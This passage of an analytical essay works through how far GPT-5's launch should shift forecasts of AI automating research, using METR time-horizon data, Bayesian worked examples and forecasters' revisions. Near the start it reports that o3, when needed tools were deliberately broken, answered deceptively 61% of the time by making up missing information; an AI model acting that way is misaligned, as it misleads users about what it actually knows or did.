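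If OpenAI had released o3 as GPT-5 in April, the coverage might still have included stories about a brilliant model that made things up, because o3 was unreliable in ways the public would have noticed. When OpenAI deliberately broke the tools that a task needed, o3 answered deceptively 61% of the time, for instance by making up the missing information. GPT-5-Thinking did so 11% of the time.

Transformer's argument is also inconsistent. It objects that the name did not suit GPT-5 because people expected each new number to mean a much larger training run. By that standard, the name did not suit o3 either, and the best candidate was GPT-4.5, which was also poorly received. The name suits o3 better only if the number stands for ability.

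The name was some evidence about OpenAI's plans, because the company had a reason to save it if it expected to release a far larger and better model within a few months. But OpenAI had revealed most of this information in February 2025, when Altman announced that GPT-5 would be a system combining much of the company's technology, including o3. Anyone who read the announcement could tell, six months before the launch, that the name no longer simply meant a bigger model.

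### What users notice and tests miss

There is still a good case for taking the disappointment seriously. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for purposes that no test covers, and they care whether an answer is usable, which is harder to score than whether it is correct. METR's own results on messy tasks and human-reviewed code also support this. In a small example from OpenAI's launch material, a showcase game about a jumping ball let the player jump repeatedly in mid-air and so reach any score. The program ran, but people who played it saw the fault at once.

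Some of the complaints also hold up under closer examination. One user, Wyatt Walls, gave several models a fake proof of a famous mathematical conjecture and asked them to rate it out of 10, five times each, with reasoning turned off. GPT-5's average of 4.7 was an improvement on GPT-4o's 6.5, but much worse than the 2 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and the 0 from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another user found GPT-5's fast model worse than Claude at grasping nuance, and roon, who worked for OpenAI, said this seemed right. OpenAI reported in its system card that the fast model had got worse at following the deploying company's instructions over a user's.

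These are real weaknesses, and a benchmark table at the highest reasoning setting would not show them. But they mostly concern the fast model and, like Marcus's examples, they aren't evidence of a slowdown without comparable judgements of earlier releases. People who remembered GPT-4 as astonishing were remembering how it compared with GPT-3.5. When Peter Gostev went back to a June 2023 version of GPT-4 to compare it with current models, he struggled to find any interesting task it could do.

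Blind comparisons cover much of the range of user experience while removing the influence of the name and the missing model menu. GPT-5's first place in LMArena's anonymous votes counts against the idea that users had detected a general weakness, although Wildeford thinks the typical voter there is a bad judge of writing. Better evidence for the users' view would come from a panel of skilled people judging old and new models blind on their own work, which Wildeford wanted for writing.

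### Checks for any launch

A verdict on GPT-5 is hard to use unless we know which model produced the answers. Someone who said they tried GPT-5 may have used the fast model, GPT-5-Thinking, a mini version after reaching the usage limit, or, on launch day, even GPT-4o. The date also matters because OpenAI changed the router and the limits several times in the first week.

A benchmark score can depend as much on the reasoning effort, the tools and the number of attempts as on the model. Scores at maximum effort help in judging what the technology can do, and scores at the default setting help in judging what most customers get. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has pointed out that progress looks faster to people who follow the slower and more expensive models. Comparing last year's expensive model with this year's cheap one will understate progress, and the reverse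 comparison will overstate it.

Impressions also depended on which earlier model people compared GPT-5 with, and how long ago that model came out. William Falcon, the head of the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that "Four to five was not noticeably better." If he meant the GPT-4 of March 2023, this is wrong, because GPT-5's time horizon is 61 times as long. If he meant the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5's fast model, OpenAI's scores on short factual questions partly support him, with 44% for GPT-4o and 46% for the fast model. Walls's test is tiny, but it is more informative than Falcon's remark because Walls named the models, turned reasoning off for all of them and included GPT-4o.

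## Calculating how far the launch should move a forecast

Two people could agree about everything GPT-5 did and still disagree about how far to move their timelines, usually because they differ on how probable the result was under each view. To apply Bayes' rule, each of them has to state those probabilities, though this does not settle the disagreement.

A hypothetical forecaster gave short timelines a 25% chance just before the launch, meaning that AI will be able to do all the research and engineering work of an AI company before 2029. Long timelines mean that this will happen later or never. The time horizons and their error bars come from METR, but the 25% and all her assumptions about growth are illustrative.

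### Three hypotheses about growth from o3 to GPT-5

Suppose she considers three hypotheses about how much the time horizon grew in the 113 days between o3 and GPT-5. Under the "jump" hypothesis, it doubled twice, the threshold Greenblatt had set for very fast progress. Under "fast", it was doubling every 120 days, roughly the recent pace when GPT-5 came out. Under "slow", it was doubling every 210 days, close to the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to early 2025.

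Each hypothesis predicts a time horizon for GPT-5. The jump hypothesis, for instance, predicts 376 minutes on TH1, four times o3's 94 minutes. METR measured 138 minutes, so a forecaster needs to know how likely measurement error is to produce a gap that large.

METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from about half the estimate to about double it. That suggests a log-normal error, which means that the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve around the logarithm of the true value. A 95% interval on a bell curve is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so on TH1:

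standard deviation = ln(281 / 68) / 3.92 ≈ 0.36

The interval on TH1.1 gives the same figure. The relative likelihood of a hypothesis is the height of the curve at the measured horizon, scaled so that a perfect prediction scores 1:

relative likelihood = e^(−z²/2), where z = ln(measured / predicted) / 0.36

For a jump on TH1, z = ln(138 / 376) / 0.36 ≈ −2.78, which gives a relative likelihood of about 0.02. The other results follow in the same way:

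| Hypothesis | Predicted horizon, TH1 | Relative likelihood, TH1 | Predicted horizon, TH1.1 | Relative likelihood, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump (two doublings) | 376 minutes | 0.02 | 484 minutes | 0.08 |
| Fast (120-day doubling) | 181 minutes | 0.76 | 232 minutes | 0.97 |
| Slow (210-day doubling) | 136 minutes | 1.00 | 176 minutes | 0.86 |
| *METR's measurement* | *138 minutes* | | *214 minutes* | |

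Both suites give strong evidence against a jump. The TH1 result was about 48 times as likely with slow growth as with a jump, and the TH1.1 result was about 13 times as likely with fast growth as with a jump.

GPT-5 barely helps her distinguish fast growth from slow growth. The likelihood ratio of fast to slow is 0.76 on TH1, which slightly favours slow growth, and 1.13 on TH1.1, which slightly favours fast growth. The two predictions differ by only about a third, and in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Kwa writes that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

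### From growth to timelines

Growth between two models is not what she wants to forecast, so she also has to say how probable each hypothesis was under short and under long timelines. Suppose she chose these figures before the launch:

| | Jump | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| If timelines are short | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| If timelines are long | 5% | 35% | 60% |

Multiplying each probability by the matching likelihood and adding up the results gives, on TH1:

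short: 0.30 × 0.02 + 0.50 × 0.76 + 0.20 × 1.00 ≈ 0.58

long: 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.35 × 0.76 + 0.60 × 1.00 ≈ 0.87

With unrounded figures, the likelihood ratio of short to long timelines is about 0.68, or about 0.79 on TH1.1. A ratio below 1 counts against short timelines. The forecaster who compared "far" with "near" used the inverse ratio. Her starting odds for short timelines were 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 0.68 lowers her probability from 25% to about 18%, and multiplying them by 0.79 lowers it to about 21%.

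The ratio does not depend on the starting belief. Someone who began at 50% would fall to 40% or 44%, and someone who began at 10% would fall to 7% or 8%.

In her table, fast growth has a fair chance even if timelines are long, because a fast trend may still not be fast enough to make them short. GPT-5's 80% time horizon was about 26 minutes, and reaching a working month of 167 hours would take about 8.6 doublings. If each doubling took 120 days, the horizon would reach a month in mid-2028, and if each took 210 days, in mid-2030. In Redwood Research's August post, Greenblatt thought it would probably take more than another year to get from a month-long horizon to automating research engineering, let alone all of AI research. A slow trend does not rule out short timelines either, since a breakthrough could follow an ordinary model.

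Past results provide little evidence about how to convert growth into dates. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzed METR's results up to GPT-5.2 and found that four growth curves fit them about equally well. Steady exponential growth put a one-month horizon at 50% success in September 2028 on average, an accelerating curve put it in November 2027, and a curve that levels off almost never reached it. The reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date, but the data barely moved the estimate of that date from its starting value. Results from many models could not distinguish these curves, so adding GPT-5's result in August 2025 could not have done so either.

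The choice of shape strongly affects the forecast. Kwa notes that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which sets how quickly the doublings speed up, can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Two forecasters who disagree about that parameter can accept every number in the likelihood table and still fill in the second table very differently.

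### Why the missing jump had to count for something

Suppose the forecaster had been able to see directly whether there was a jump, with no measurement error. Before the launch, she gave a jump an overall probability of 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 11%. Most of that came from short timelines, so seeing one would have raised her belief in short timelines from 25% to 67%. Not seeing one has to lower it:

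0.11 × 67% + 0.89 × 20% ≈ 25%

She had about an 11% chance of ending up at 67% and about an 89% chance of ending up at 20%, which average out to the 25% she started with. If she had planned to rise to 67% after a jump and stay at 25% otherwise, the average would have been about 30%, and she should have started there.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, calls this rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Statisticians know it as the law of total expectation. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and a possible observation E:

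P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Although expected updates therefore cancel out, the direction of an update can still be predictable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains this point, which people sometimes get wrong, in an essay that used GPT-5 as an example two years before its release. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election can be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make them slightly more confident. The 1% chance of a huge loss of confidence balances this. In the same way, our forecaster could predict in July that she would probably lengthen her timelines slightly in August.

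Greenblatt was therefore right to treat the absence of very fast progress as evidence. But by the same rule, the less people expected a spectacular GPT-5, the less an ordinary one should have changed their forecasts. If a jump had a 15% chance under short timelines, as in the earlier example of a 6-hour horizon, its absence would have lowered her forecast only to about 23%.

Yudkowsky illustrates the opposite error with Friedrich Spee, a priest who in 1631 described how witch trials treated both fear and calm as proof of guilt. Calm counted because witches were said to pretend to be innocent. Someone would make the same error about AI by saying that a brilliant GPT-5 shows AGI is near, while a mediocre one shows that OpenAI is hiding something better. Each claim could be true of some launch, but the two results cannot both raise the same person's belief in short timelines. A sceptic would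 make the error by treating every modest model as proof that progress has hit a wall and every impressive one as hype.

### Discounting a bad reception for OpenAI's motives

Many people who changed their minds in August had never looked at METR's figures. They had read the reviews or tried ChatGPT themselves, and they treated their disappointment as evidence. That disappointment needs its own likelihood ratio, because a launch can disappoint for reasons unrelated to how fast AI is improving.

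One such reason is that the launch may have been *product-led*, meaning that OpenAI was aiming for a model it could afford to serve to everyone rather than the most capable one it could build. A reader of Greenblatt's August post on Redwood Research's blog suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest possible model, undercut Anthropic's prices, or avoid alarming the public.

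Suppose that a product-led launch has an 80% chance of disappointing people, whether timelines are short or long. Suppose that any other launch has a 40% chance of doing so if timelines are short and an 80% chance if they are long. If the forecaster were sure that the launch was not product-led, her ratio would be 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.50, and she would fall from 25% to 14%. If she had thought before the reviews that there was a 70% chance it was product-led, she would get:

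short: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

long: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.80

The ratio weakens to 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85, and her forecast falls only to 22%. Allowing for a product motive removes most of the update, but some remains because there is still a 30% chance that OpenAI was trying for something better.

The 70% probability that the launch was product-led has to come from evidence other than the reception, such as the small training run and OpenAI's announcement in July that GPT-5 would not match its experimental mathematics model. On these numbers, the disappointment raises that probability only to 73%, because a launch of the other kind would often have disappointed people too.

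Anyone who discounts a bad launch because OpenAI was building a product should discount a good one for the same reason. Under the same assumptions, an enthusiastic reception would have had a ratio of 3 without the discount, enough to move the forecaster from 25% to 50%. With the discount, the ratio would have been 1.6 and she would have reached only 35%. In July, one reader of a Redwood Research post correctly treated good and bad news alike. The reader thought GPT-5 might be well behind OpenAI's internal models but would still be informative if it turned out unexpectedly good or bad.

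### When the motive is itself evidence

The calculation assumes that a product-led launch was equally likely under short and long timelines. A commenter on Yadav's *Notes and updates on GPT-5* disputed this. The commenter wrote that people who called GPT-5 a product release rather than a much larger model never asked why it wasn't one. The commenter's answer was that OpenAI had tried to build a much larger model and could not yet do it, despite two years and enormous spending.

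If that is right, the excuse is itself evidence against short timelines. Suppose a product-led launch had a 55% chance under short timelines and a 75% chance under long ones, which still averages 70% for our forecaster. If she then learned for certain that the launch was product-led, the reception would no longer be evidence either way, but the motive would have a likelihood ratio of 0.55 / 0.75, or about 0.73. Her probability of short timelines would fall to about 20%, slightly lower than with the simple 70% discount.

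Someone in the same exchange replied by citing the shortage of computing power, which would have been about as likely under either view. The more the shortage explains OpenAI's choice, the closer the two probabilities are and the weaker the motive is as evidence.

A poor launch can also be evidence about the company behind it. In his review of early reactions, Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had botched the rollout and was using more hype for less impressive products, and he told readers to "update accordingly." A reader who follows this advice should trust OpenAI's publicity less before its next launch, and so give less weight to any excitement or disappointment about that launch.

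### Counting the same evidence twice

Each of the three likelihood ratios looks reasonable on its own, but multiplying them together would count the same modest model three times. The ratios are 0.68 on TH1, 0.79 on TH1.1 and 0.50 for the reception without a discount. Their product is about 0.27, which would mistakenly lower a forecaster's probability from 25% to 8%.

Multiplying ratios is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. The TH1 and TH1.1 results are not. Even if she already knew that timelines were short, the TH1 result would help her predict the TH1.1 result, because both suites test the same two models and 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 came from TH1. METR points to this overlap when it compares the two trends. She should use one suite, or a figure between the two, which would leave her at about 20%.

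The same problem affects the reception. People were assumed to be more likely to like GPT-5 under short timelines because it would have been a better model, but METR's measurement already captures most of that difference. Given a two-hour horizon, the reception GPT-5 got may be almost equally likely under both views. METR published its estimate around the day of the launch, so forecasters never had to use the reception as a substitute. The reception still adds a little evidence, because users do kinds of work that METR does not test, but a ratio of 0.85 is probably too strong once the horizon is known.

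The forecaster's 30% for a jump was a prediction about the model OpenAI would release, so it should already allow for the chance that OpenAI had a better model and chose not to release it. If she discounts her result after the launch because of that same chance, she counts it twice.

The size of an update also depends on the date of the forecast it starts from, which is harder to notice. Greenblatt's confidence in fast progress had already fallen by July. When a reader asked whether he was reacting too strongly to a single model, he replied that most of his change did not come from GPT-5, and that the launch had prompted him to write up his updates from the year. He suggested that "My timeline updates from 2025 as of GPT-5" might have been a more accurate title. Anyone who had already reacted to the earlier models and then copied his whole change as a reaction to the launch would have counted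 the evidence from the first half of 2025 twice.

Wildeford passed on a rumour that OpenAI had considered giving the name GPT-5 to o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, but that each had fallen short. If so, anyone who had followed GPT-4.5 already knew part of the disappointing news before August.

The starting date can reverse the result. A forecaster whose 25% dated from February 2025 should measure growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, to GPT-5. With the same error of 0.36, the likelihood ratio of fast to slow growth over that period is about 1.6 on TH1 and 5.2 on TH1.1. Both favour fast growth because the period includes o3's gain. Someone who lengthened their timelines when GPT-5 failed to repeat that gain, but had not shortened them when o3 came out, counted only the 2025 evidence for slow growth.

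### Errors that o3 and GPT-5 share

The figure of 0.36 comes from GPT-5's interval alone and leaves out the uncertainty in METR's estimate of o3's horizon. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the standard deviation for the growth between them would be about 0.48 on TH1 and 0.44 on TH1.1.

But the errors are not independent, and the part they share cancels out when she compares the two models. METR calculates each model's interval separately, so the size of the shared part can't be worked out from the published intervals. A standard deviation of 0.36 implies a correlation of about 0.4. It is also a quarter below 0.48, which fits reasonably well with Kwa's remark that error bars are "a bit smaller" for comparisons between models.

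The correlation could be higher, since Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete. Some of that correlation exists only because every model does better on short tasks. At a correlation of 0.9, the extreme case used for doubling times, the standard deviation falls to about 0.16 on TH1 and 0.17 on TH1.1. The forecaster would then end up at 13% with TH1 and 23% with TH1.1.

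More precision within each suite has widened the gap between the two suites' results. The ratio of fast to slow growth is now 0.24 on one and 1.7 on the other, and both can't be right for the same two models. METR's revision of the tasks shifted the comparison by more than such small errors would usually allow, so a correlation of 0.9 probably understates the uncertainty. The version with independent errors gives 20% and 21%. Factors specific to one company also put real models above or below a trend, which is another reason to use wide errors.

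Errors can also carry over from one launch to the next. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was above the long-run trend. If part of that was luck with the tasks, METR overestimated growth up to April and underestimated it from April to August. These errors would roughly cancel out for a forecaster who updated after both launches, but one who updated only in August would get a false impression of a slowdown.

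### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the forecaster's belief in short timelines after the launch. She starts at 25% in every row.

| Assumption | After TH1 | After TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 18% | 21% |
| Independent errors in the two horizons | 20% | 21% |
| Errors with a correlation of 0.9 | 13% | 23% |
| Short timelines imply 60% jump, 30% fast, 10% slow | 12% | 14% |
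| Short timelines imply 15% jump, 60% fast, 25% slow | 21% | 24% |
| Short timelines imply 5% jump, 75% fast, 20% slow | 23% | 26% |

The last three rows differ only in why the forecaster believed in short timelines. If she was relying on a sudden jump, GPT-5 should roughly halve her belief. If she was relying on steady fast growth, GPT-5 should hardly change her belief, and on TH1.1 it makes her slightly more confident. The post *How to update if pre-training is dead* makes a similar point about an earlier argument. People who thought AGI was close mainly because of larger pretraining runs, and who now think those runs have stopped producing gains, should change their minds a lot, and people who had other reasons should change theirs less.

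Smaller technical choices can change which trend looks better, but not the overall conclusion. Excluding spurious failures would raise GPT-5's horizon on TH1 from 138 to about 161 minutes. If o3's horizon stayed the same, the ratio of fast to slow growth would rise from 0.76 to 1.06, and the forecaster would end up at 20% instead of 18%. METR's March 2026 correction has the opposite effect. If it lowered only GPT-5's horizon, which is the extreme case, she would end up at 18% instead of 21% on TH1.1.

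The calculation also works backwards, to check someone else's update. Suppose a person says that GPT-5's time horizon alone took them from 25% to 10%. That requires a ratio of one third. To get it, they must have given a jump, which even Greenblatt had called unlikely, about a 67% chance under short timelines on the TH1 figures, or about 76% on TH1.1. This assumes that they share the forecaster's view of long timelines and split the rest of their short-timelines probability between fast and slow growth as she did.

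## How forecasters and officials changed their views after the launch

The same backward calculation works on forecasts published in 2025 if they gave enough detail, but most did not. In the posts that Mowshowitz collected after the launch, one person wrote that everyone was realising they would still have jobs in 2030, and another asked whether everyone's timelines had just got longer. Neither gave a milestone or a probability. Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave both numbers and reasons, so readers can check how much of their change came from GPT-5.

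### Greenblatt's revision

Greenblatt published his new forecast on 20 August 2025, in a post for Redwood Research. His milestone was full automation of AI research. At the start of the year he had given it about a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. He now gave it about 15% and 45%. In odds:

by 2029: from 25/75 ≈ 0.33 to 15/85 ≈ 0.18, a factor of 0.53

by 2033: from 50/50 = 1 to 45/55 ≈ 0.82, a factor of 0.82

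If he updated by Bayes' rule, the first factor means he judged the 2025 evidence to be about half as likely if automation arrives before 2029 as if it does not.

Although Greenblatt's timelines lengthened overall, his probability of automation in 2029–2032 rose from 25% to 30%. He took ten percentage points away from the years before 2029, moving five to 2029–2032 and five to 2033 or later.

His reasoning starts from METR's time horizons. He expected them to double about every 170 days over the next two years. That is slower than the 135 days he had calculated for 2025 so far, because he suspected that o3 had brought a one-off bump and that progress since then had been closer to the historical average. At 170 days per doubling, the 50% horizon would reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. The 80% horizon has further to go. GPT-5's was about 8.6 doublings short of a working month:

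8.6 × 170 days ≈ 4 years, or roughly August 2029

He thought AI might then begin to speed up AI research substantially. His median for getting from month-long tasks to automated research engineering was around two years, and he guessed that automating the rest of AI research would take another three months to a year and a half. Adding these to August 2029 gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033. Adding central estimates is a crude way to find a median, but the result is fairly consistent with his 45% probability by the start of 2033.

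The 2029 forecast requires faster progress at every stage. To reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028, horizons would have to double every 96 days on average, and he gave that a 25% chance. AI would then have one year to get through both remaining stages, which he considered unlikely even with progress that fast. If "unlikely" means less than half, this route contributes under 12.5%, and the rest of his 15% must come from elsewhere. It probably comes from breakthroughs, since he wrote that most scenarios with full automation before 2028 now seemed to require one. GPT-5 provided little evidence about that part of his forecast, because a model can land close to the trend whether or not a breakthrough comes later.

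He also saw an argument for raising the 2033 figure. A year of progress on or above the trend made it less likely that AI had started to level off soon after GPT-4, so extrapolating was safer. But he decided that this did not outweigh the absence of the very fast progress he had thought quite plausible. The two considerations partly cancel over eight years, which helps explain why his figure for the later date changed so much less than his figure for the earlier one.

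He counted GPT-5 among several training runs "much bigger than GPT-4" that had brought no large jump. That premise looks weaker now, because GPT-5's training run was probably smaller than those of GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Those two models support his point much better.

Greenblatt told a reader at Redwood Research that most of his update did not come from GPT-5, which limits how much of it the launch can explain. If the launch had accounted for exactly half of the change, it would have multiplied his odds by √0.53, or about 0.73, and lowered his 2029 forecast from between 19% and 20% to 15%. The launch therefore lowered his forecast by four or five percentage points at most, well short of the ten points in his whole revision. The factor of 0.73 is in the same range as the hypothetical forecaster's likelihood ratios of 0.68 and 0.79.

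### Kokotajlo and Lifland

The two *AI 2027* authors forecast a broader milestone, AGI in the sense of AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. AI Futures Project published a dated history of their medians:

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | around 2030 | 2035 |

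Kokotajlo made most of his revision in August. The day after talking with Greenblatt, he recommended Greenblatt's post, said he agreed with its direction and gave the end of 2029 as his own median, about a year and a half later than his April median. His revision and Greenblatt's therefore do not count as two independent readings of the evidence.

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt still disagreed about whether growth in time horizons would speed up. Greenblatt's trend had horizons doubling every 170 days. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that they would grow at least twice as fast as that before AI reached month-long tasks, because each doubling would be easier than the last. Greenblatt put the chance at 10% or 15%. He argued that the data so far fitted a steady exponential well. He also argued that people need much the same skills for a task of several months as for one of several years, but fewer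 for a task of a day or a week. He expected the point where skills carry over to much longer tasks to come even later in AI. GPT-5 could not settle the disagreement because a steady trend and an accelerating one implied almost the same result for August.

In November, Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario and that his forecast was now "around 2030". The AI Futures Project plots this as mid-2030 because it treats any year given without a month as the middle of that year. The apparent half-year delay since August may result entirely from that convention.

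For comparison, in 2020 his median fell from about 2050 to 2030, and in late 2022, when he joined OpenAI, it fell from 2029 to 2027. He had already pushed it back to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic persuaded him that the gap between high benchmark scores and real research work was large. He added that events like the slowdown in pretraining had probably shaped his intuitions.

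Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July, before OpenAI released GPT-5. He attributed the change to corrections to the group's forecasting model and to "downlift", presumably METR's experiment in which AI tools made programmers slower. In November he moved it to 2035 because of early results from a new forecasting model. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers charity with a podcast on AI, reports that the group's first model did not account for further improvements getting harder to find as AI improves. Including this pushed the group's dates back by one to two years. GPT-5's time horizon may have influenced the new model's inputs, but Lifland does not mention it as a reason for either change.

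### How readers can get the size and the cause wrong

In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. A typical article, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that the group's update had moved fully autonomous coding from 2027, the year given in *AI 2027*, to "the early 2030s", and that the new forecast put superintelligence in 2034.

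AI Futures Project objected to this kind of comparison in several papers. The old date was the single most likely year, while the new ones came from running the new model with median values for its parameters. Those values were Lifland's, so the output did not represent Kokotajlo's view. Subtracting 2027 from 2034 to get a seven-year shift also mixes two different milestones. On a consistent measure, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, or about two and a half years.

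The Irish Examiner's article does not blame GPT-5, but a reader who remembered August's gloomy headlines could easily assume GPT-5 was the cause. The title of Greenblatt's post encourages the same mistake by putting GPT-5 first and the rest of 2025 in brackets.

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, tried to explain why so many people in the field lengthened their timelines during 2025, and his explanation barely involves the launch. Many had hoped that training models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, would also make them good at messier work such as organising an event. Over the year it became apparent that this was not happening much. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his timelines, because he had seen such generalisation as one plausible route to very rapid gains.

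Another reason was the amount of compute that reasoning models needed. Wiblin reports that more than two-thirds of their improvement came from giving them longer to think. There were enough chips to let models think for a minute in ordinary use, but not for ten or a hundred minutes. Reinforcement learning also took a lot of compute, since a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right. Toby Ord estimated that it might use compute a millionth as efficiently as pretraining had.

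Wiblin is not confident that these arguments justified the pessimism. Companies have run into diminishing returns several times before, and each time they have found something else to scale up. But his account of why people changed their minds is more convincing than one that starts with GPT-5's launch on 7 August, because evidence about cost and generalisation accumulated over months. The launch was a single, widely reported event, so it was the easiest thing to cite afterwards.

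### People who hardly moved

Mowshowitz revised his forecast in the same way as Greenblatt but gave no numbers. He considered GPT-5 strong evidence against very rapid progress and weak evidence for slower progress in general, so he thought people should give less probability to the earliest dates and move their median somewhat later. He thought many were overreacting. He also suspected that fewer made-up facts could explain all of GPT-5's gain on METR's tasks, which would mean that the model had become more reliable without becoming much more intelligent. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* also describes his timelines as modestly longer, even though GPT-5 was on trend.

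Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called GPT-5 a "tiny update". In his view, OpenAI might have avoided a larger pretrained model because pretraining had hit a limit, because the next step was taking longer to get right, or because its customers did not need one. AGI might require better pretrained models, or reinforcement learning on existing ones might be enough. He argued that there would be much effect on timelines only if pretraining had hit a limit and AGI needed more of it.

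The effect can be small, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that GPT-5 raised Hobbhahn's probability of a pretraining limit from 30% to 40%, and that he gave a 50% chance that AGI needs better pretrained models. The probability that both are true would then rise from 15% to 20%. If AGI by some date were impossible if both were true and 30% likely otherwise, his forecast would fall from about 26% to 24%.

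Hobbhahn added that most of his belief in short timelines came from scaling up reinforcement learning. This part of his argument is the most open to challenge, because Wildeford drew nearly the opposite lesson. He thought GPT-5 ruled out reinforcement learning scaling quickly and bringing very rapid progress, though he remained unsure about its longer-run returns and about whether pretraining was dead. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from one model that OpenAI finished in a hurry. But Greenblatt had also considered reinforcement learning the most likely source of a jump in 2025, and no jump came. Hobbhahn's tiny update was about right if he expected reinforcement learning to work steadily, but too small if his short timelines depended on it working fast.

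Samuel Hammond, an economist who works on AI policy, saw no reason for a big update in either direction. He thought GPT-5 was on trend, and he knew from OpenAI's statements that the company had stronger coding models internally. In his view, people who change their minds dramatically with each incremental data point are misapplying Bayes' rule. That is good advice against large updates, but the lack of a jump in capability still justified a small one.

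Stephen McAleer, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that progress in chatbots was starting to top out while progress in automating AI research was steadily improving, and that this second kind of progress might become harder to see from outside. Someone who accepted both claims could expect better everyday assistants to arrive later without changing their forecast for automated AI research. However, McAleer offered no measurements, and he worked for the company whose product had just disappointed people.

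Dean Ball, who had just left a White House job in AI policy, said that people alleging a slowdown because of GPT-5 were fooling themselves. He argued, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that the improvement from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to o3 in April 2025 was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. METR's time horizons support a weaker claim, that progress was faster. Depending on the task suite, the horizon grew between 10-fold and 20-fold in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, which is less than the 23-fold or 33-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but that increase took 34 months. Ball's comparison also stops at o3, so it is good evidence against the claim that AI had barely improved since GPT-4 but doesn't address whether progress slowed after April 2025.

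Anthropic did not change its prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. At the end of August its co-founder Jack Clark still thought things were pretty well on track. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, put the chance of powerful AI by then at about 6%. He gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it were more precise and included intermediate predictions that people could check. Without those, neither GPT-5 nor any other 2025 model could clearly count for or against the prediction.

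### Forecasts from larger groups

Individual forecasters who explain themselves may not be typical, so it helps to look at crowds. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has had more than a thousand forecasters. Three copies of its forecast survive from useful dates:

| Date | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
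| 9 August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |

The Metaculus median moved later by 27 months in the 24 weeks between February and 9 August, and by another 11 months over the next 12 weeks. Most of the delay was therefore in place within two days of the launch, and the pace slowed slightly afterwards.

The lower quartile moved 13 months later in the first period and 11 months later in the second, although the second was half as long. The upper quartile moved about three and a half years later in each. So forecasters shifted probability away from early dates and towards very late ones faster after the launch than before it. Three snapshots are too few to separate the effect of GPT-5 from the effects of other events that autumn or of new people joining the question. The August snapshot may also include some first reactions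 to the launch.

80,000 Hours gives a different starting point, reporting that the Metaculus median for what it calls strong AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later. Both accounts can be right if forecasters first brought their dates forward during the excitement over reasoning models and then pushed them back. In that case, the median had moved by one year between January and 9 August but by more than two between February and 9 August, so the size of the shift depends heavily on the baseline.

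Two expert surveys from that summer are less useful for measuring a change. METR (2025) published a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute on 20 August, covering eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, counting both computing power and better algorithms. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%, but nobody had asked either group this question before the launch.

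In the pilot, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18% when they imagined AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Both groups thought that superhuman scores on day-long research tasks would tell them little, because many already expected such scores by 2027. By that standard, GPT-5's two-hour time horizon in August 2025, which was close to what the trend had implied, would not have changed their forecasts much.

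The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel, which it first asked between June and August 2025 how much AI would affect society by 2040. Some of those answers came before the launch and some after, so they can't be used as a pre-launch baseline. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the same people expected slightly more impact when asked again the following spring. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how the mood had swung back by then.

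### The reaction in Washington

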